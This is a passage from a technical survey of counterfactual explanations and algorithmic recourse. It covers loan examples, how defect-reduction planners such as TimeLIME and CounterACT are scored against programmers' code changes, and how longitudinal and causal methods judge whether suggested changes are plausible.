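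The 33-to-8 result is weaker evidence for personal settings than it looks. The study had no control group, and asking for new plans deleted any unsaved ones. People who kept looking therefore saw more personalised plans and could lose the default ones. Participants were also role-playing, and none had to carry out a plan.

A lender might object to how much GAM Coach reveals. If our applicant could test any length of credit history between 5 and 20 years, she could find the ten-year threshold in four tries by halving the range each time. GAM Coach also runs entirely in the user's browser, so the lender would have to send her the model itself. Barocas and colleagues doubt that companies worried about trade secrets or gaming would allow such extensive exploration.

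### What personal limits cost

Setting limits can also leave a person with no good fix. Budde and colleagues measured how often this happens, using partly synthetic loan data in which people could change their income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. They distinguish hard constraints, which rule out changing a feature, from soft constraints, which make some changes less preferred. Both methods they tested account for how changing one feature affects others. One, an exhaustive search, used the exact equations behind the data and accepted only plausible profiles, defined as those at least as common as the person's current one. The other, a neural network called iCARMA, was much faster but favored plausible profiles without requiring them.

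The researchers chose at random which features each simulated person could change.

| Features the person can change | Valid, exhaustive search | Valid, iCARMA | Plausible, iCARMA | Distance, exhaustive search | Distance, iCARMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 99.9% | 89% | 0.057 | 0.069 |
| 3 | 80% | 99.5% | 69% | 0.070 | 0.073 |
| 2 | 54% | 99.1% | 48% | 0.078 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 22% | 84% | 26% | 0.077 | 0.076 |

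With only one changeable feature, the exhaustive search found a valid and plausible fix for 22% of people. iCARMA found valid fixes for far more people, but mostly by suggesting unusual profiles. Budde and colleagues conclude that hard constraints have little effect on distance. However, the distances cover only valid fixes, so they leave out the people the constraints affected most, who got no valid fix.

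To test soft constraints, the researchers gave each simulated person a random ranking of the four features. When iCARMA ignored the rankings, 85% of people got a plan that changed their least-preferred feature. When it penalized changes to lower-ranked features more heavily, in equal steps down the ranking, this fell to 3%. Validity hardly changed, and the average distance rose from 0.069 to 0.077. With the same penalties, the exhaustive search still suggested the least-preferred change to 44% of people, down from 61%. Because a low ranking doesn't rule a change out, impossible changes still have to be marked as impossible.

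Budde and colleagues say that soft constraints involve milder trade-offs than hard ones, which is true for validity but not always for plausibility. With these rankings, the plausibility of iCARMA's suggestions fell from 89% to 53%, below the 60% it achieved when the number of changeable features was also random. The trade-off was milder when people scored each feature separately, with 65% of suggestions plausible.

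They suggest asking people for their limits before the search and refining the plan with them afterwards. The lender would then need to ask our applicant the comparison question only if both fixes were open to her.

### When groups face different limits

Personal limits can also make a system less fair than it appears. Budde and colleagues randomly assigned each simulated person a race, which didn't affect their other features or the classifier's decision. They then let each person change only two features. People with a "privileged" profile were more likely to be able to change their income and savings, while people with the other profile were more likely to be able to change their loan amount and duration. They gave the privileged profile to 90% of white people and 5% of non-white people.

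The cost and plausibility of the recommendations then differed between racial groups, although race affected only what people could change. Women already got costlier and less plausible recommendations than men when everyone could change all four features. That gap grew even when the researchers assigned the profiles at random, and grew more when they gave the privileged profile to the top quarter of earners. When the profiles depended on race, non-white women fared worst.

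The researchers built these differences in limits into the simulation, so the results don't measure how large such gaps are in real lending. They show that a fairness check can miss a gap if it assumes that everyone can make the same changes. Suppose two applicants have identical features and neither has trouble waiting, but one cannot earn more. With the MADs used above, a check that ignored this would give both a cost of 1.5, for raising income and cutting debt. For the applicant who cannot earn more, the lowest available cost is actually 2, and that fix requires a six-year wait.

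## Do suggested code changes match what programmers did?

Suggested code changes sometimes match what programmers did, but the usual score exaggerates how often. Anything the plan does not mention and the programmers did not change counts as a match, so a plan that recommends nothing can score well. Even a match between recommended and actual changes does not show that the plan would have helped.

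When a software project publishes a new release, anyone can compare each file with its previous version to see what the programmers changed. Most studies of choosing between fixes use simulated people, who leave no such record.

The classifiers in this field predict which files contain defects, or bugs. Their features are code metrics, which are numbers calculated from the source code, such as a file's length in lines or how many other parts of the code it depends on. The file corresponds to the loan applicant, and "defective" to "reject". An explainer suggests a plan, such as cutting the file to under 300 lines, and the next release shows whether the programmers did that.

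Programmers change metrics only indirectly, though, by editing code. Peng and Menzies (2020), in *Defect Reduction Planning (using TimeLIME)*, applied each of 16 standard ways of reorganising code ten times to random parts of their projects and recorded which metrics changed. Splitting a long method (a named block of code) into shorter ones lowered the average complexity of the methods but raised their number. A programmer who used this technique could not follow a plan to lower complexity and leave every other metric unchanged.

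### Three releases

The standard test comes from Krishna and Menzies (2017), in *Learning Actionable Analytics from Multiple Software Projects*. They call it the K-test, and it needs three consecutive releases of the same project:

1. Train the planner on the oldest release.
2. Use it to suggest changes to the files that had reported defects in the middle release.
3. Measure the same files in the newest release, then calculate how far the programmers' changes match the plan and how many defects appeared or disappeared.

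The planner has no access to the newest release, and the programmers never saw the plans. To measure the match, Krishna and Menzies use an overlap score:

overlap = |D ∩ P| / |D ∪ P|

D is the set of changes the programmers made, and P is the set of changes in the plan. The score is the number of changes in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them.

Krishna and Menzies give a worked example with nine metrics. The programmers changed five of them to values in the range the plan recommended, and changed two that the plan would have left alone. The plan recommended no change to the last two, and the programmers made none. The formula gives 5/7, or 71%, but Krishna and Menzies count the two unchanged metrics as matches and get 7/9, or 78%. The difference is small here because most of the metrics changed.

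Their own planner, XTREE, sorts files with a decision tree. It finds the branch a file falls into and a nearby branch where defects are rarer, and the plan is the difference between the two. In tests on ten Java projects, programmers' changes to most files overlapped with XTREE's plans by more than 75%. For three older planners, which recommend lowering any metric that exceeds a cut-off, the overlap was 25% or less on most files.

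### Keeping to changes with a precedent

LIME, which fits a straight line to a classifier's outputs near one case, can also produce plans for changing code. Each plan is to move every metric that pushes the prediction towards "defective" into a different range. Peng and Menzies object that these plans often call for changes that nobody on the project has ever made.

Their version, TimeLIME, adds two restrictions. It considers only the five metrics, out of 20, that changed most between earlier releases. It then looks in the project's records for the same combination of changes and, if it finds none, tries a smaller combination. To measure how much a metric changed, Peng and Menzies use a statistic called Hedges' g:

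g = (average in one release − average in the other) / pooled standard deviation

This picks out metrics whose average shifted. If half the files had grown and the other half had shrunk by the same number of lines, g would be zero for length even though every file had changed.

They illustrate the overlap score with a made-up file that has four metrics, all rescaled from 0 to 1. Cohesion is how much a file's methods use the same data, and coupling is how many other parts of the code the file is connected to.

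| Metric | Middle release | Plan | Newest release | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average method complexity | 0.2 | No change | 0.2 | Yes |
| Lines of code | 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.3 | No |
| Lack of cohesion | 0.9 | 0 to 0.9 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Coupling | 0.5 | No change | 0.2 | No |

The plan and the programmers' changes match on two of the four metrics, so the overlap is 50%. But lack of cohesion is the only metric that the programmers changed as the plan recommended. Complexity matches because the plan didn't recommend changing it and the programmers didn't change it. If we count only the three metrics that the plan said to change or the programmers changed, the overlap is 1/3.

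Both recommended ranges in the example include the file's present value, so if nobody had changed the file, all four metrics would have matched and the overlap would have been 100%. A real TimeLIME plan is supposed to move a metric out of its present range. Still, wide ranges are easier to match than narrow ones, and Peng and Menzies accept that a planner should probably get more credit for a narrow one.

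### An empty plan can score 80%

If few metrics change between releases, the score mostly reflects agreement about the unchanged ones. For example, if programmers change four of a file's 20 metrics, a plan that recommends no changes still matches on the other 16.

| Plan | Overlap, unchanged metrics included | Overlap, planned or changed metrics only |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends nothing | 16/20 = 80% | 0/4 = 0% |
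| Gets two of the four changes right, recommends nothing else | 18/20 = 90% | 2/4 = 50% |
| Gets all four right, recommends six others that did not happen | 14/20 = 70% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Recommends five changes, none of which happened | 11/20 = 55% | 0/9 = 0% |

The third plan anticipates everything the programmers did and still scores lower than the empty one.

Precision and recall avoid this problem because they ignore metrics that the plan leaves alone and the programmers did not change:

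precision = planned changes that happened / all planned changes

recall = planned changes that happened / (planned changes that happened + changes to metrics the plan left alone)

The empty plan has a recall of zero, and its precision is undefined because it has no changes to divide by. The third plan has a recall of 100% because it includes every change the programmers made, but its precision is only 40% because it also includes many changes they did not make. In the four-metric example, precision and recall are both 1/2.

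Peng and Menzies report both kinds of score. They ran nine trials on eight open-source Java projects, including Ant, Camel and Xalan, using a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) as the classifier. The table shows their results averaged over the trials.

| Planner | Overlap | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeLIME | 88% | 74% | 59% |
| LIME | 58% | 69% | 61% |
| XTREE | 53% | 36% | 25% |
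| Shatnawi's cut-offs | 53% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Random changes | 45% | 6% | 3% |

XTREE and Shatnawi's method, one of the three older planners, had the same overlap, but programmers made about a third of the changes XTREE suggested and almost none of those Shatnawi's method suggested. In the most extreme case, Xalan, Shatnawi's method had a median overlap of 90%, with a precision of 1% and a recall of 0%. Even the random planner had an overlap of 70% there, with a precision and recall of 1%.

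TimeLIME's main result was a median overlap of 80%, although the medians for the separate trials run from 75% to 100%. It had the highest overlap of these planners in every trial. Its lead over ordinary LIME nearly disappears on precision and recall, and a statistical test put the two methods in the same top group on both scores. These figures are hard to reconcile, because on any one file two plans with the same precision and recall must have about the same overlap. The 30-point gap in overlap may come from how Peng and Menzies averaged the results. Either way, the evidence that both methods predict programmers' changes better than cut-offs or chance holds on all three scores, but the evidence that TimeLIME predicts them better than LIME depends on the score used.

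### From releases to single commits

In *Mining Action Rules for Defect Reduction Planning*, Oueslati, Laberge and colleagues (2024) got closer matches without a black-box classifier. Their planner, CounterACT, looks for pairs of rules in a project's past data that share one condition and differ in another. In their example, files with an average complexity above 1.4 and a coupling above 14 were defective 91% of the time. Most files above the same complexity threshold but with a coupling of 14 or less were clean. CounterACT therefore suggests reducing the coupling of a complex, highly coupled file to 14 or less. When it finds several plans for a file, it picks the one that most resembles past fixes.

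On the same nine trials that Peng and Menzies used, CounterACT's plans had an average overlap of 95%, compared with 79% for TimeLIME. CounterACT's precision was 82% and its recall was 96%.

Oueslati and colleagues then repeated the test on commits from five projects, including Kafka and ZooKeeper. A commit is a single recorded change to the code, and a release may contain hundreds. For each commit that had introduced a bug into a file, they compared the plan with a later, clean commit to the same file. CounterACT's overlap fell to 86%, and TimeLIME's fell to 38%. (The paper's figures for the separate projects average slightly less, at 84% and 35%.) A single commit may affect only a few metrics, so when a planner recommends many changes, most of them will not match the commit.

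These overlap scores also count unchanged metrics. The paper reports F1 scores too, which combine precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Dividing an F1 score by 2 minus that score gives the stricter kind of overlap, which counts only metrics that the plan or the programmers changed. CounterACT's F1 of 88% by release corresponds to a strict overlap of about 79%, and its F1 of 73% by commit corresponds to about 57%. These conversions are approximate because they treat an average like a single case. Even so, 57% is much lower than 86%.

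Some of CounterACT's lead may come from tuning. Oueslati and colleagues tried several limits on how many metrics a plan could change, and chose ten because it gave the best results on the data they report. They gave the other planners the same limit, although TimeLIME's inventors had used five. Choosing the plan that best resembles past fixes made little difference, even though the test measures resemblance. The overlap was 86.1% with that method and 85.5% when they chose the plan whose rule had the most support in the data.

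### Did defects fall where the plans matched?

A plan is meant to reduce defects, so the K-test also counts defects. Krishna and Menzies report that when programmers' changes mostly overlapped with XTREE's plans, there could be far fewer defects. In one Camel trial, files with at least 75% overlap lost 439 defects and gained 74.

But most files had a high overlap, so most of the defects that disappeared would have been in those files even if the plans were useless. A fairer test is to compare the defects removed with the defects added at each level of overlap. These totals combine the 17 trials that Krishna and Menzies give figures for.

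| Overlap with XTREE's plan | Defects removed | Defects added | Removed for each one added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 173 | 94 | 1.8 |
| 25% to 50% | 796 | 292 | 2.7 |
| 50% to 75% | 586 | 239 | 2.5 |
| 75% or more | 2,464 | 1,108 | 2.2 |

The files that matched best did no better than those in the two middle groups. One trial on Xalan strongly affects this result, because its best-matching files lost 83 defects and gained 388. Without that trial, the ratio rises steadily from 2.6 in the lowest group to 3.3 in the highest. The data are therefore consistent with either a small benefit from matching the plan or no benefit.

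Peng and Menzies, and later Oueslati and colleagues, use a single improvement score instead:

improvement = sum of (overlap × defects removed) / sum of defects removed

The sums include all files, and a file that gained defects counts as a negative number. TimeLIME got the best score in eight of its nine trials, and CounterACT later beat every other planner in all nine, with an average of 91%.

The improvement score mostly measures overlap again. If every file has an overlap of 90%, the score is 90% whatever happened to the defects. An empty plan with an overlap of 80% on every file would likewise get an improvement score of 80%. Oueslati and colleagues describe the score as a correlation between overlap and defect reduction, but a correlation would depend on whether files with a higher overlap lost more defects than files with a lower overlap.

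TimeLIME's improvement score on Log4j was 78%, even though the defects in the project's files rose from 83 in the middle release to 120 in the newest. The score's denominator is therefore −37, so its numerator must be about −29. By the published formula, then, a high score on Log4j means that the plans resembled changes that went with more defects.

There is also reason to expect defects to fall without a plan, because the K-test includes only files with reported defects in the middle release. Some of those files will have had an unusually bad release and would probably have had fewer defects in the next one anyway. The total number of defects fell in eight of the nine trials.

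### Plans that leave the prediction unchanged

None of these scores measures validity, which here means that the classifier would stop labeling a file defective after programmers followed the plan. TimeLIME builds its plans from LIME's linear approximation of the classifier and the project's history, and never runs the classifier on the changed file.

*Can We Trust the Actionable Guidance from Explainable AI Techniques* (Lee, 2025) examined whether suggested code changes match what programmers did in 32 releases of nine large projects. The code in Verssae's *Replication Package for "Can We Trust the Actionable Guidance"* covers three planners (TimeLIME, SQAPlanner and a tuned version of LIME). It changes a file's metrics as the planner advises and checks whether the prediction flips.

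SQAPlanner has a better claim to being practical than most, because Rajapaksha, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2021), in *SQAPlanner*, designed it around what software teams said they wanted. It gives four kinds of rule. For a file of 200 lines, these might be:

- Files over 150 lines tend to be defective, which counts against this one.
- Files under 500 lines tend to be clean, which counts in its favour.
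- Files over 300 lines tend to be defective, so avoid letting it grow that far.
- Files under 100 lines tend to be clean, so try to shorten it to that.

Beckers asked that explanations of loan decisions tell people what to protect as well as what to change, and the third rule does part of this. Rajapaksha and colleagues also used three consecutive releases and found that SQAPlanner could give guidance applicable to the next release for 55% to 87% of defective files. They note that the rules describe associations, which may not be causal.

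Lee's results were worse. In this simulation, following the guidance did not always stop the classifier from predicting a defect. The guidance also failed to pinpoint the changes that would have altered the prediction, and it differed from the changes programmers typically make in their projects. Lee concludes that the guidance is not yet reliable enough to justify spending limited debugging time on it.

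The first two findings are compatible with a high overlap. Suppose a classifier flags any file that has more than 300 lines or a coupling above 14, and one file has 500 lines and a coupling of 20. The project's programmers often shorten files but seldom reduce coupling, so a planner based on their past changes recommends cutting the file to under 300 lines. The programmers do so in the next release. The plan has perfect precision and recall, but the classifier still flags the file because of its coupling. TimeLIME can have this problem by design, because the metrics that programmers change most often may not be the ones that would flip the prediction.

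The third finding does conflict with the claim that TimeLIME's plans resemble programmers' usual changes. Part of the explanation may be that the high scores included unchanged metrics. The projects also differed, and only Camel appears in both TimeLIME's trials and the collection that SQAPlanner and Lee used. TimeLIME's overlap had already halved when Oueslati and colleagues moved from releases to commits, so its agreement with programmers seems to depend a good deal on the setting. Lee's study did not cover CounterACT, so its results should not count against that method.

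Lee proposes counterfactual explanations as a possible alternative. A valid one would flip the prediction, but the smallest change that flips it may be one no programmer would make.

### Explainers disagree about where to start

If two explainers recommend different changes to the same file, the next release can closely match only one of them. Such disagreements are common. *XMENTOR* (Roy, Roy and colleagues, 2026) applied LIME, SHAP and a related attribution method, BreakDown, to defect predictions for nine projects. The methods often picked the same metrics but ranked them differently. They disagreed less often about whether a metric made a defect more or less likely.

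For one file, LIME and SHAP both ranked the number of lines first. SHAP ranked the number of recently deleted lines second, but LIME ranked it fifth. The average number of paths through the code counted towards a defect in LIME's explanation and against one in SHAP's. A programmer working down either list would therefore start with the number of lines, but the next change would depend on which list they used.

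Roy and colleagues built a plug-in for a code editor that merges the three lists into one. In a study with 42 practitioners, 37 of whom installed it, nearly 90% preferred the merged version. A single list is easier to use, so this preference is not evidence that the merged list is correct. In the paper's worked example, the merged top five includes a feature that has no effect according to two of the three methods. When Roy and colleagues had GPT-5 review the explanations, its reviews repeatedly listed a lack of concrete next steps as a weakness of all of them, including the merged ones.

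### What a match can show

A plan may be good even if it doesn't match what the programmer did. Suppose the lender tells our loan applicant to wait six years, but she gets the loan by changing her income and debt. The advice was valid, but it named one feature and she changed two others, so its precision and recall are both zero. Programmers have far more options than she does, and a file's next version records only the one they chose.

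However, if programmers on a project almost never make a certain kind of change, there is reason to suspect that the change is hard or unattractive. The K-test is most useful for detecting such changes. Shatnawi's cut-offs had a precision close to zero in all nine trials. This is a strong sign that the method suggests changes programmers do not make, but it is not proof, because nobody had asked the programmers to make them.

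A plan may match programmers' changes only because it recommends what they usually do. Software tends to grow, so a planner that recommends making files longer will often match. TimeLIME's most frequent plan for the Poi project was to increase the lines of code, the average size of the methods and the number of methods a class can call on, and to reduce the share of data that the class keeps private. Making files bigger is unlikely to be a good general remedy for defects, but Poi's files could easily have grown regardless of the plan.

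Researchers could compare TimeLIME and CounterACT with a planner that ignores defects and recommends whatever changes were most common in earlier releases. If that planner's recommendations matched programmers' changes equally well, the match between TimeLIME's or CounterACT's plans and those changes would not be evidence of how to fix a defective file. The published comparisons include random plans, cut-offs and other defect planners, but not a planner of this kind. Researchers could also check whether the plans resemble changes to clean files, which needed no fix, as closely as they resemble changes to defective ones.

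Even if programmers' changes matched a plan more closely than habit would explain, this would not show that the plan helps, because the programmers never saw it. If files that changed as planned lost more defects than other files, the programmers may simply have had more time to reorganise the code and fix bugs in those files. All three groups that ran these tests acknowledge this limit. Krishna and Menzies say that their results do not establish causes, Peng and Menzies call the K-test a statement of historical observation, and Oueslati and colleagues say that only a study in which developers are told to follow the plans could show that one planner fixes more bugs than another. In such a study, researchers could give developers plans for a random half of the flagged files and later compare the defects in the two halves.

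Oueslati and colleagues ran a small experiment in which a language model, rather than a programmer, followed the plans. They asked CodeLlama, a model much weaker than today's, to fix each of 40 random bugs from Kafka, first with only the faulty code and the commit message, and then with CounterACT's plan added to the prompt.

| Did the fix pass the tests? | Bugs |
|---|---|
| With and without the plan | 14 |
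| Only with the plan | 14 |
| Only without the plan | 0 |
| Neither | 12 |

In one case, a method left out the headers when it calculated a record's size. CounterACT's plan was to increase the number of parameters (the inputs a method receives) and change no other metric. CodeLlama fixed the method when given this plan as a hint, but without it left the bug in place and added a line to log a warning.

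This is better evidence than any overlap score that a plan can contain useful information, because the two prompts differed only in the plan. But the experiment had no prompt with an irrelevant plan, so some of the improvement could have come from asking for specific changes of any kind. A human programmer who already understood the code might have learned nothing from being told to add a parameter.

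## Do suggested changes resemble changes recorded in people over time?

In a test on hospital records, about three-quarters of a standard method's suggestions altered something that had not changed for any recorded patient. Restricting the method to vital signs removed that problem, but it then had no suggestions for almost half the patients. There is hardly any evidence for borrowers, because a test needs measurements of the same person at two times. Lenders seldom publish such repeated records of applicants, unlike software projects, which publish every release of their code.

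### States and changes

A lender's file from a single day shows each borrower's situation that day, but not how they got there. Finding a change requires measuring the same borrower at two different times and taking the difference.

Methods that favour profiles close to real cases use data on people at a single point in time, not on how they change. A nurse with eight years in the same post is an ordinary profile, but a shop assistant with seven years in her job cannot match it next year. Records of change would include people who switched profession and people who stayed another year in their jobs, but nobody who did both. Asemota and Hooker give this combination as an example of what longitudinal data can rule out.

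### Scoring a suggestion against the records

Their longitudinal distance measures how far a suggested change is from the most similar changes on record. Let x be the person's present features, e the suggested profile and Dᵢ the change recorded for person i. The score is:

L = (1/s) × sum over the s closest records of ‖(e − x) − Dᵢ‖

The number s sets how many records to compare with. Take the suggestion that our applicant raise her income by 5 and cut her debt by 5, and suppose the lender has recorded changes for three other borrowers. If we add up the absolute differences, the distances are:

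| Recorded change | Difference in income | Difference in debt | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income +4, debt −1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Income +6, debt −6 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Income 0, debt +3 | 5 | 8 | 13 |

With s = 2, the score is the average of 5 and 2, which is 3.5. With s = 1, the score would be 2, so one unusual borrower could make a suggestion look normal. Averaging over several records reduces this risk.

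Asemota and Hooker also divide each feature's difference by a measure of how much recorded changes in that feature vary. A modest raise therefore counts as a large change if few incomes move much within a year, even though incomes differ greatly between people.

The formula has two weaknesses as a guide for one person. It doesn't account for the person's current features, so a raise of 5 gets the same score for someone who earns 35 as for someone who earns 350. Asemota and Hooker leave this problem to future work. The score also depends on the time between measurements. If the lender's records are a year apart, every borrower's credit history has grown by exactly one year, and no record resembles our applicant's six-year wait. Scaling makes this worse because the recorded changes in history don't vary. The measure of variation is therefore zero, and any suggestion other than one more year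 gets an enormous score. Waiting would look like her least plausible option, although her history will lengthen whatever she does.

### Hospital patients, four hours apart

The main experiment used MIMIC-III, a collection of electronic health records. Asemota and Hooker trained a random forest to predict which patients would develop acute respiratory failure within four hours of admission, using 1,350 features measured on arrival. The recorded changes were the differences between those measurements and a second set taken four hours later. They used DiCE to generate ten counterfactuals for each patient predicted to develop the condition. In one run every feature could change, and in the other only the 20 features derived from vital signs could.

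| | All features | Vital signs only |
|---|---|---|
| Features changed, on average | 30 | 5 |
| Suggestions with a longitudinal distance above 100,000 | 74% | 0% |
| Patients for whom DiCE found counterfactuals | 229 | 120 |
| Share of those patients with a plausible one | Under a third | All |

The figure of 100,000 comes from the scaling. Asemota and Hooker added 0.00001 to each feature's measure of variation to avoid dividing by zero, so if a feature never changed in the records, altering it by one unit adds 1/0.00001, or 100,000, to the distance. About half of the suggestions in the first run altered a feature that the paper treats as immutable, such as religion or hospital ward. Others altered features that could change in principle but never did for any recorded patient. With vital signs only, no suggestion scored above 20.

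A suggestion counted as plausible if it scored below the value expected for a feature that had changed in just one patient. Even by this lenient standard, most patients got no plausible suggestion when all features could change.

Asemota and Hooker conclude that plausibility and validity are in tension, because the restriction left 109 patients without a counterfactual. But more patients had a plausible counterfactual with the restriction than without it, when about 76 (a third of 229) had one. Most of the counterfactuals that patients lost were implausible.

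The experiment also compared longitudinal distance with ordinary distance, the sum of the changes in each feature. For vital signs, the two increased together roughly linearly, because most vital signs change at similar rates. The relationship was much weaker when all features could change, because altering one feature that rarely changes could sharply increase the longitudinal distance. Ordinary distance is therefore a reasonable substitute only when the features are about equally changeable, which is not true of a loan applicant's features.

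### Simulated careers

Asemota and Hooker's second experiment used the Adult-Income data, which describe each person only once, so they simulated changes over time. They let some people swap careers with someone of the same education, let some gain a qualification first, and made everyone one to ten years older. They then ran two versions of the same search, one for small changes to few features and the other for small changes with a low longitudinal distance. The classifier predicted whether someone earned more than $30,000 (44% of people in the data) or more than $50,000 (24%).

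| | Ordinary, $30,000 | Longitudinal, $30,000 | Ordinary, $50,000 | Longitudinal, $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid suggestions | 96% | 90% | 93% | 53% |
| People with no valid suggestion | 0% | 3% | 2% | 22% |
| People with ten valid suggestions | 75% | 65% | 72% | 31% |
| Suggestions that change an "immutable" feature | 73% | 0% | 84% | 0% |

The last row contains zeros because the simulation never changed anyone's race, nationality or marital status, so the search was penalised for altering them. The zeros show that the distance can pick up such limits from records without anyone listing them, but they do not show that the suggestions resemble real careers. The distance can also pick up a limit that does not exist, as it did with marital status, since people do marry and divorce.

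The paper prints suggestions for two people. For a 33-year-old Black woman with a federal job, the ordinary search suggested becoming a white husband, or a wife from Scotland. The longitudinal search suggested transport work, which did not change the prediction. For a 37-year-old white man, the longitudinal search found two routes through further education that did change it. Asemota and Hooker explain that women and Black people earn less on average in the data and that the classifier had learned to use this. If a classifier relies on features that people cannot change, more realistic suggestions will leave some people with no way to get the other decision.

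One of the man's routes had him gain a vocational degree and age 16 years, to 53, though nobody in the simulation aged by more than ten years. A route with a low longitudinal distance is less likely to include changes that were never recorded, but it can still include them.

### Recorded changes need not be choices

Asemota and Hooker warn against recommending a change just because it has happened before, since recorded changes may not have been deliberate. For example, a borrower's debt may have fallen because she inherited money.

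*Using Longitudinal Data for Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, a shorter version of the work by Asemota and Hooker, proposes doctors as users, looking for ways to lower a patient's risk. In the hospital data, though, vital signs can change over four hours because of the illness, the treatment or both. A recorded fall in breathing rate shows that such a fall is possible, but a doctor would still need to know which treatment produces it.

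Asemota and Hooker add that people who receive recommendations may change differently from people who do not, so records of people who received no advice could be a poor guide to how people change once a lender starts giving it. The records may also be incomplete or cover an unrepresentative group.

### Circumstances move on while a person acts

Even if the applicant makes exactly the suggested change, other things about her will have changed by the time she reapplies. Lash and Street (2016), in *Realistic risk-mitigating recommendations via inverse classification*, accounted for the predictable changes. They used three rounds of examinations from the Atherosclerosis Risk in Communities study, which began following about 16,000 people in 1987. Their program recommended changes to lower a patient's risk of heart disease or stroke, then recalculated the risk using the patient's age and other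 unchangeable features as recorded at the next examination. The estimates differed from those that assumed the patient followed the advice instantly.

The study also had repeated measurements of weight and exercise, which could have shown whether patients ever made changes like the recommended ones. Lash and Street did not make that comparison.

Other circumstances change unpredictably and never appear in the data. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives the example of a student who fails an exam without having gone to office hours and is told to go before the resit two weeks later. Her score also depends on her ability, stress and sleep, none of which the university measures. Her ability will be much the same at the resit, but her stress and sleep may change. Most earlier work on recourse assumes that all such unmeasured circumstances stay exactly the same.

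In the paper's model, a student passes with a score of at least 1, and:

score = office hours + 2 × ability − stress + sleep

Office hours count as 1 if she attended and 0 if not. The other three variables are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose her ability and stress are both 1 and her sleep is −1, so she scores 0 and fails. The table gives her chance of passing the resit under different assumptions.

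| Assumption | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| She attends, and nothing else changes | 100% |
| She attends, her stress and sleep vary afresh, and we know her ability | 92% |
| She attends, her stress and sleep vary afresh, and we know only her first score | 50% |
| The same, but she does not attend | 29% |

The paper gives 76% instead of 92% because its calculation counts ability once, but the formula counts it twice. The 50% figure is the most useful to an adviser, who can see her score but not her ability.

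By the same equations, 29% of the students who scored 0 would pass the resit without going to office hours, because their stress or sleep improved (last row). If half of a university's advised students passed and it credited the advice with all of those passes, its estimate of the benefit would be more than twice the actual benefit.

### Linking a person's rank before and after

Plečko and colleagues use ranks to model what persists. Suppose our applicant's debt of 15 is higher than that of 80% of people with her income of 35. Her rank roughly summarizes everything unmeasured that affects her debt, such as spending habits and recent emergencies. If her income rises to 40, her debt may change too. To predict her new debt, we need to know where she will rank among people who earn 40.

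A copula is a formula that describes how two ranks are related, whatever the underlying amounts are. Plečko and colleagues use Frank's copula, which has a single adjustable number, Kendall's τ. Everyone keeps the same rank when τ is 1, and the old rank doesn't help predict the new one when τ is 0. At τ = 2/3, two people picked at random have a five-in-six chance of keeping their relative order.

Suppose 60% of people who earn 40 have a debt of 10 or less. The raise alone would get the applicant approved only if she fell from the 80th percentile for debt to the 60th or below.

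| Kendall's τ | Chance that the raise alone is enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2/3 | 12% |
| 0 | 60% |

Researchers cannot determine τ from data collected at a single moment, however many people the data cover, because each person's rank is recorded only once. When repeat measurements are unavailable, Plečko and colleagues recommend trying several values of τ and reporting how much the answer depends on them.

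The calculation also assumes that people whose income rises to 40 will have the same spread of debts as people who already earned 40. Plečko and colleagues call the underlying condition post-recourse stability. It fails in one version of the exam example, where students are more stressed and sleep less before the resit. If everyone attends office hours, the average score is −1 instead of 1, so the extra stress and lost sleep lower scores by twice as much as attending raises them.

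### Testing the model without repeat applicants

Plečko and colleagues define recourse data as measurements of people taken before a decision and, for those refused, again after they have acted. A researcher can use these paired measurements to estimate τ and then check whether Frank's copula fits.

The check compares the recorded pairs of ranks with the pattern the fitted copula predicts, and adds up the squared gaps. Some gap will appear by chance even if the copula is right, so the researcher generates many artificial datasets from the fitted copula, refits the model to each one and measures the gap again. If the real gap is larger than nearly all the artificial ones, the copula does not fit. The cause could be the wrong type of copula, a failure of stability, or a mistake about which features affect which.

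Plečko and colleagues had no real recourse data, so they used the HELOC dataset, which describes 10,459 applicants for home-equity credit once each. Their first experiment took refused applicants who had kept fewer than 70% of their accounts free of late payments and were using over 50% of their available revolving credit. They simulated raising the first figure to 85% and lowering the second to 20%, with τ set between 0.7 and 1. As expected, lower values of τ gave a wider range of possible outcomes for the same person.

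The later experiments used artificial applicants with before-and-after records, generated from equations fitted to the HELOC data. In one version, the ranks followed Frank's copula with τ = 2/3. In the other, every rank rose by a random amount, which violates both the copula and stability. Applied to 500 pairs of records at a time, the test behaved as it should on the first version and usually detected the violation in the second.

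When the copula failed, a third method did better by learning directly from the pairs, using each person's earlier values as well as the new ones. A theorem for linear models explains why the earlier values help. If the unmeasured influences before and after have a correlation of ρ, using the earlier record multiplies the unexplained variance by 1 − ρ², given enough data. In the exam example ρ is 2/3, so knowing the first score removes four-ninths of the unexplained variance in the second.

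These results show that the methods work when the artificial data have the assumed structure. They do not show how stable real applicants' circumstances are, which is the main thing a lender would need to know.

### Where before-and-after records exist

Data that follow people over time are more available in medical research than in lending. MIMIC-III and the heart study that Lash and Street used both include repeated measurements of the same people, although researchers need permission to use the heart data. The credit datasets most common in this field, including HELOC, describe each applicant only once.

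Lenders keep records of repeat applications, and some economists have studied them through private agreements or confidential credit registers. Lenders rarely publish these records, probably mainly because linked applications make a person easier to identify and could show competitors where the lender's threshold lies. An applicant refused in March and approved in June may have changed only one or two things.

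The public dataset from Home Credit, a consumer lender, is a partial exception. It lists all previous applications by clients who have loans in the sample, according to a data description hosted by 01Founders, a coding school. Baselight, a data-hosting site, describes a similar file that marks each application as approved, cancelled, refused or an unused offer. However, people whom Home Credit refused and who never got a loan would be missing, so the data could make refusals look easier to reverse than they are.

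The Chinese platform Renrendai provides fuller evidence because it posted loan requests online for individual investors to fund. *What does not kill us makes us stronger* (Caglayan, Talavera and colleagues, 2022) followed its applicants from 2010 to 2018.

| Stage | Applicants | Funded |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 575,965 | 421,182 (73%) |
| Second request, after one failure | 27,655 | 804 (3%) |

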